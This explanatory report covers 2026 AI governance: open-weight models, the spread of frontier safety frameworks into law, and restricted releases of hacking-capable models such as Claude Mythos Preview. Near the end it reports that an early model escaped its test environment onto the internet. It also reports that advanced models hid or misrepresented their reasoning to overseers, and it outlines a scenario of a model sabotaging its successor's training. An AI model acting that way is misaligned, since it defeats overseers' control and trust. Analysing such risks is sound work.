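On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. These companies had used Chinese models for customer service, coding and inventory.

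According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), China deliberately promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. The chairs compared the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

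The comparison is only partly convincing. Switching may be expensive for a company that has built its products around one model, but the developer cannot turn off or alter a copy that runs on the company's own computers. The chairs' stronger concern was that Chinese models might behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests would not detect. This directly challenges the claim that openness makes a model safe because everyone can inspect it.

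The chairs' first group of recommendations was to "Build the American Alternative", because they thought the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance. They did not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. In September Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Ergo appeared 11 days after the House report, too soon for the report to have inspired it, but Amazon was clearly aware of the contest, since it advertised Ergo as first among American open models on all seven coding tests it reported.

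### Where openness is assumed

Security researchers treat publication after a deadline as the rule and make exceptions case by case. Project Zero had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines by 2025, and it lists each extension publicly. It could shorten its deadline in 2026 with a clear explanation because it had written down why it chose 90 days.

AI developers are less consistent. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss with tests of that specific model. Even Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, it announced when it would publish the weights, before outsiders had time to study how people might misuse the model. The American politicians who want more open models mostly argue about which country should supply them.

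The reasons for openness have changed as the models have. The 2019 arguments that language models were harmless or cheap to replicate do not easily apply to a model that is three months behind the best in the world and that few organisations could afford to train. Market share and national influence are real reasons to publish such a model, but they do not show whether publishing it is safe. Where developers and politicians rely on them alone, the norm of openness has moved away from its original justification.

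## How did one company's safety policy become a model for others and for law?

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the results with a threshold for high risk that it had set in advance. The threshold came from the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to particular model capabilities. Anthropic had issued the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and wanted other companies to copy it. When it announced a later version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. Both happened, and Anthropic then changed the RSP itself.

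### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A developer with a policy of this kind works through four steps:

1. It names a dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's was giving people substantially more help in causing a catastrophe than they could get from search engines and textbooks.
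2. It tests for that capability during and after training. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because someone who stole the model could remove its training to refuse harmful requests.
3. It matches safeguards to the results. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others stop customers from misusing the model.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it stops training or delays release until they are.

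The tests must be frequent enough that a model cannot become dangerous between two of them. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model with older methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. At worst, a model would cross that threshold just after one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. This margin depends on the tests finding what a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on a model's capabilities.

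### Levels borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered obviously harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to help a criminal much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

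The comparison works best for containment. Laboratories take more precautions against a pathogen escaping as the danger grows, and developers do the same against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic itself pointed out that the comparison fits poorly in one way, because the highest biosafety levels apply to pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it".

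Laboratories also usually know which organism they are handling, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it has made, and the tests may be inconclusive. Laboratories don't offer their most dangerous pathogens to the public either, so biosafety gave little guidance on release, which was half of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if experts attacked it and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It warned that a model might never pass this test if its weights were public, since users could remove the safeguards. The policy also allowed for trusted access, under which Anthropic could, for example, let vetted cancer researchers use biological capabilities that it withheld from everyone else.

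The borrowed levels were therefore useful for explaining the general idea but gave Anthropic little help in deciding where one level should end and the next begin. This was later one of Anthropic's reasons for abandoning them.

### The first copies

Anthropic shared credit for the framework with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group later renamed METR, who were developing the idea. The British government was also promoting it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It described its promise to pause as perhaps the RSP's "most notable aspect".

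OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic later counted both as successes for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Their form and timing support that claim, but METR's work and British encouragement might have led both companies to something similar anyway.

The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of copying. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes twelve of them side by side. Anthropic set one threshold at significant help with weapons for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI set a similar one for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The Korean company Naver aimed to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also had a three-month schedule, but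 it used a factor of six as the safety margin and required the interval between tests to be smaller than that. If Naver took the number from Anthropic, it didn't keep the original reason for it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks for severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more joined later, and by December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

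METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. (IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices.) All six except Inflection were known for open-weight models, which may partly explain why they had not. As METR points out, safeguards on a model's use work only while the developer keeps control of the weights. But Meta published a framework even though it had also released open weights.

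### What the frameworks share

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks included each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the model's use | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
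| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company adopted the elements that a careful business would probably want anyway, but fewer adopted those that could force them to give up a product. A third of the frameworks had no conditions for halting development, although Anthropic had considered its promise to pause to be the most notable part of the original policy.

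Even companies that included the same element could mean very different things by it. Microsoft said it would pause development and release if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. OpenAI's leaders could accept any risk that remained after its safety advisers had made their recommendations. Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits. It would release a system that answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Companies mainly adopted the form of a framework and filled in their own standards.

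### Laws that require a framework

Once frameworks were common, legislators could require developers to have one and follow it, with or without specifying what it had to contain.

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of weights. The legislators built on the existing norm, noting that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice".

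But the law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. A company with a weak framework could apparently comply if the framework covered the ten subjects and the company followed it and did not mislead anyone about it. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was deliberately undemanding, as Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

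New York moved in the same direction. Its legislature originally passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

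The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's almost word for word, including the finding about best practice. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also lets a state office make rules, so officials might eventually say more about what a framework should contain.

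#### The European code

The European Union went into more detail about what a safety policy should contain. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says developers can rely on that chapter to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

A framework under the code must divide each relevant risk into measurable tiers based largely on what models can do, with at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must also outline the safeguards for each tier, set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing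 or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

#### A reason to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a framework it wrote has a reason to promise less and to keep its legal promises separate from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

One reason it gives is that the law and the RSP define catastrophe differently. Under California's law, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people can qualify. By 2026 the RSP mainly addressed threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The state may therefore enforce a different document from the one that inspired its law, although the law also forbids companies from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere.

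### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic revised the RSP several times before making its largest change. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six and replaced its fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards that month.

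Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting weights from well-resourced state hackers, for instance, moved from the first group to the second. Anthropic also stopped listing specific safeguards for future levels and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever safeguards they use.

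| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Future models | A fixed set of safeguards for each level, defined in advance | Recommended arguments that risk is low |
| Main public evidence | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
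| Goals for future safety work | Requirements for the next level | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

The new Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that could add significant risk. In each report, the company must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

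#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that no company could control the total risk by itself. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also found the thresholds harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible for one company to implement alone, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped.

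In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

The difficulty with thresholds is the best-supported of these reasons, because it comes from more than two years of trying to apply them. The argument about competitors rests on a forecast that Anthropic could have made in 2023.

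#### The objections

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred ambitious goals. He was not working at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

Others objected to the suggestion that the promise had always depended on what competitors did. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described it that way and had said only that the company might revise the policy as it learned more. The commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

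Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought admitting such risks in a report would alarm people much less than a pause would. If Anthropic believed that only regulation could solve the problem, they argued, it should campaign harder for regulation. Still, they viewed the change more favorably after studying it closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

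### If competitors do less

In 2023 Anthropic explicitly refused to use other companies' models to justify weaker safeguards, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a system likely to cause a global catastrophe. It would lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it would not count information available from competing models.

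Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In 2026 it replaced its promise of strong safeguards with a promise of weaker ones, to which it will add more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

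Other companies have similar exceptions. Google DeepMind can accept a model's security if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must acknowledge the change publicly. Both exceptions came after Anthropic's broader one of 2024, so the two companies may have copied that too, but competition gave each its own reason to want one.

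If each company may relax its safeguards to match the others, protection could decline across the industry without any company breaking its framework. This is the marginal-risk problem again, because each step looks small compared with what other companies have already done. California's law still follows Anthropic's stricter principle of 2023. It excludes harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind.

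### The threshold for faster AI research

The new policy, version 3.0, set a threshold for how much a model could speed up AI research. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. It withheld the model from general release, although the RSP did not require this.

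In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold calls for unusually ambitious security projects, close monitoring of the company's own AI development, and reports that outsiders review, but it does not automatically require a pause. In 2023, Anthropic had guessed that autonomous AI research would be one of the capabilities defining ASL-4, and it had promised to stop training if it reached a new level without the right safeguards.

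### The older form in other frameworks and in law

METR's 2025 comparison used the version of Anthropic's RSP that still included the promise to pause, which was out of date two months later. Seven other companies' frameworks in the comparison still had conditions for halting development. Williams and Freund feared that some of these companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken those conditions without adopting Risk Reports in return.

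California and New York both require a framework, but they would let a company replace a promise to pause with a promise to publish reports if it explains why. They have preserved the practice of writing a framework but largely let companies decide its purpose. Anthropic has issued four more versions of its framework since February, the latest listed in July 2026.

The European code preserves much more of the 2023 policy, including tiers set in advance, safeguards for each tier, and the promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It was finished seven months before Anthropic reported that preset levels were too ambiguous, and companies that sign will probably have the same problem. But Anthropic gave up its promise mainly because competitors might not make the same one. That reason is much weaker for a rule that applies to all of them, and Anthropic now says that the best way to carry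 out its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to govern every relevant developer.

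## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld, and who followed?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It withheld the model largely because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Elsewhere in the card, it gives a low rating to the catastrophic risks it assessed under the policy: chemical and biological weapons, models that act against people's intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research.

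Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was the most prominent of its kind since GPT-2. Anthropic based it on a judgment about that one model, outside the framework it had written for dangerous models. Other developers could copy what Anthropic did, but they had no threshold for deciding when to do it.

### The feared harm

Most software has security flaws, and many go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, AI models can now find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that if anyone could use such a model, cyberattacks would become much more frequent and destructive.

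The test results mostly support this fear. In CyberGym, a public benchmark, models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from general descriptions. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The gap was much wider when the models had to turn a flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 did this twice in several hundred attempts with flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The Firefox result needs some caution, though, because Anthropic's formal test based on these flaws left out some of the browser's usual defences. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes in that test also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

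Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended networks on its own. The result is much weaker evidence of how it would do against a well-defended network.

### Who got the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

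Anthropic monitored these users' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, because it trusted the users and because some defensive work looks like an attack. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it eventually wanted to offer models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

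Anthropic had thus said what harm it feared, what kind of people would keep access and under what condition it would end the restriction, but it gave no measure of how strong the safeguards had to be. In April it predicted only that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

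Anthropic delayed the release so that defenders could repair their software first, but repairing flaws proved slower than finding them. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

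### OpenAI's earlier programme

OpenAI had begun vetting users of its most capable hacking models two months before Anthropic's announcement. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate a cyberattack but took "a precautionary approach".

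OpenAI did not withhold the model. Customers could use it while automated monitors checked for suspicious activity. The monitors sometimes interfered with honest work, because a request to find flaws in a program might come from its owner or from a criminal. To reduce this interference, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offers fewer restrictions to people who prove their identity and lets security teams ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, the company hoped that "very few users" would need to join.

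OpenAI first used trusted access to relax restrictions for some people, whereas Anthropic used it to keep a model from everyone without that access.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive and was not significantly more capable.

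| April and May 2026 | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 50 organisations | Planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a smaller group using the Cyber models |
| Vetting | Anthropic selected organisations that build or maintain important software | Identity checks, and a further application for the Cyber models |
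| What everyone else could use | Less capable Claude models | The ordinary version of the same model, with safeguards |
| Stated aim | Secure critical software before similar models spread | Make defensive tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse" |

OpenAI presented its scheme as the more democratic one. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria that it can increasingly automate. But its most permissive model still required an extra application, and the developer Willison (2026) thought this did not feel "particularly different" from Project Glasswing.

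#### Was it a copy?

The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls the April expansion a direct response to Anthropic. The timing fits, but OpenAI did not mention Anthropic. Anthropic's decision may have affected when OpenAI made its announcement and how it described the programme, but cannot explain the programme itself, because a week is hardly long enough to train and test a special version of a model.

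OpenAI also declined to copy the most important part of Anthropic's decision, which was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. About two weeks later, in late April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran both models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

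The two companies disagreed about whether safeguards were ready. On 14 April OpenAI judged its safeguards strong enough for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, at least one company was wrong about the danger or about the safeguards.

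### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. It gave existing Glasswing users Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, and for attempts by competitors to distill the model. If a classifier detects one of those topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so they caught some harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

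#### Did Anthropic meet its own condition?

Fable 5 did well by the standard of April, which was to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks when nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner found that it refused every harmful one-off request about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known methods of getting round safeguards. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, one that works for any request, but found none.

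In June Anthropic described the condition more strictly, as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and said they were "robust enough for a general release". The evidence for this is weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal bypass in brief testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before people used them widely. This is a sensible goal, but a lower standard than reliable prevention.

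The timing also raises doubts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient. On 2 June, only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards they needed. It could hardly have built them in a week. Perhaps it was still finishing its tests, or it settled for less than it had described. Outsiders tested the safeguards, but nobody outside the company had to agree that the condition was met.

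The condition was easier to meet because Anthropic gave the public most of the model's general abilities but limited the hacking skills that had caused the concern to vetted users. The restriction now fitted its original reason more closely, which is the opposite of drift. The distillation classifiers are harder to assess because, although Anthropic argued that copied models might lack safeguards, blocking copies also protects its business.

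Anthropic had also arrived at an arrangement much like OpenAI's, with a safeguarded model for everyone and a more permissive version for vetted users. In October it opened a larger verification programme that security teams could apply to, with three levels of access. It had mentioned plans for such a programme in April, so it may not have taken the idea from OpenAI. Still, of the two companies, Anthropic moved further towards the other's form of release.

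The split has lasted, apart from an interruption in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, again share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use the less restricted version.

### Google's restricted releases

Google followed Anthropic more closely than OpenAI did. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, and initially limited it to governments and trusted partners. Google published neither its criteria for choosing them nor a date for wider release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

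In September Google started the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners, to give governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms early access to such models. Flynn (2026), Google's head of security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that this gave defenders a "vital adaptation window" before attackers could exploit the new capabilities.

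Google's reason for its policy is essentially Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing. Google had been one of Glasswing's first partners, so it knew firsthand how the scheme worked. It might have reached the same policy independently as its own models got better at hacking, but the similar form and reasoning make copying likely.

Both of these were specialised models. On 28 October Google went further and restricted its strongest general model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after releasing its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, to everyone. Carbon went first to "a subset of cyber defenders", and Google planned to widen access through the Fairwind programme. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the programme's conditions, which include a background check, a record of how members use the model and a ban on passing access to others. Developers and consumers would get Carbon "as soon as possible".

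Thirteen days later, on 10 November, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to businesses, paying developers, and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). By comparison, the public had waited nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google was still testing the safeguards, and 13 days could have been enough to finish. But it was a very short time for defenders to adapt. Anthropic had found that a single serious flaw took about two weeks to fix, and defenders first had to find the flaws. If later restricted releases are equally brief, giving defenders the model first could become customary but do little to protect anyone.

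Not every developer followed. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made it impossible to limit the model to defenders.

### Objections to selective access

Some people suspected that Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-2, was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The Decoder reports that Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected the caution to be justified this time. In his own post, he called the risks credible and the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

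Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but its evidence was certainly better than OpenAI's had been in 2019. By May, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. Anthropic reported that about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. The model's ratings therefore overstated the danger, though the checks still confirmed more than 1,000 serious flaws.

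A second objection is that selective access favours large companies. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's broader release implies this objection, because limiting such tools to a few technology giants leaves out most organisations, including hospitals, local governments and small security firms. The article counts only 11 organisations with access to Mythos Preview and omits the 40 or so others, but these probably included few hospitals, local governments or small security firms either.

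Anthropic could reply that a hospital doesn't need the model to benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix the software it uses. That is a good reason to begin with the companies that make widely used software. In June Anthropic also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare, power and water. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

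The reply works less well for companies that sell security services, because a better security product mainly benefits the firm that sells it, whereas a fixed flaw protects everyone who installs the repair. Two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could use Mythos Preview while smaller competitors could not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous capabilities and still make money from them.

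Even if Anthropic chose its partners well, critics can object that a private company should not make that choice. OpenAI raised this problem when it complained about central decisions, but it still writes the criteria and reviews the applications for its own programme. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. The H5N1 plan had failed in 2012 partly because no agency would take responsibility for deciding who could see the details. In 2026 the developers took that responsibility themselves, so access could begin at once, but rejected applicants had no independent body to appeal to.

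Vetted users also have to let the developer monitor their use. OpenAI may require users of its most permissive models to give up an option that stops it from keeping their data. The Next Web warns that those records, if stolen, would show which systems had unfixed flaws. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It plans to let large customers store the data on their own systems, where automated monitoring would still run.

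### Models kept inside the company

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but used it internally. Its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5. Employees surveyed by Anthropic estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although the company calculated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

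For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Even so, The Decoder reports that an early version got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet during internal testing.

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the public should ever get the strongest models, and people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

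In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because criminals might use it, but Axios's sources were worried that the models themselves would deceive the people overseeing them. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, because the model might also deceive a trustworthy user.

The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how widely employees shared these views, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

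#### The case for compulsory release

On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed requiring a new model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). He wanted to add this rule to a legal waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested. During that period, at first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one.

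Patel would let companies build safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons before releasing a model. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building other models. A model that its developer cannot control might sabotage its successor's training or leave weaknesses that help the successor escape. He compares the company to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. He also argues that public use would reveal problems with a model's behaviour, alert governments to how fast AI was advancing, and prevent one company from gaining too much power.

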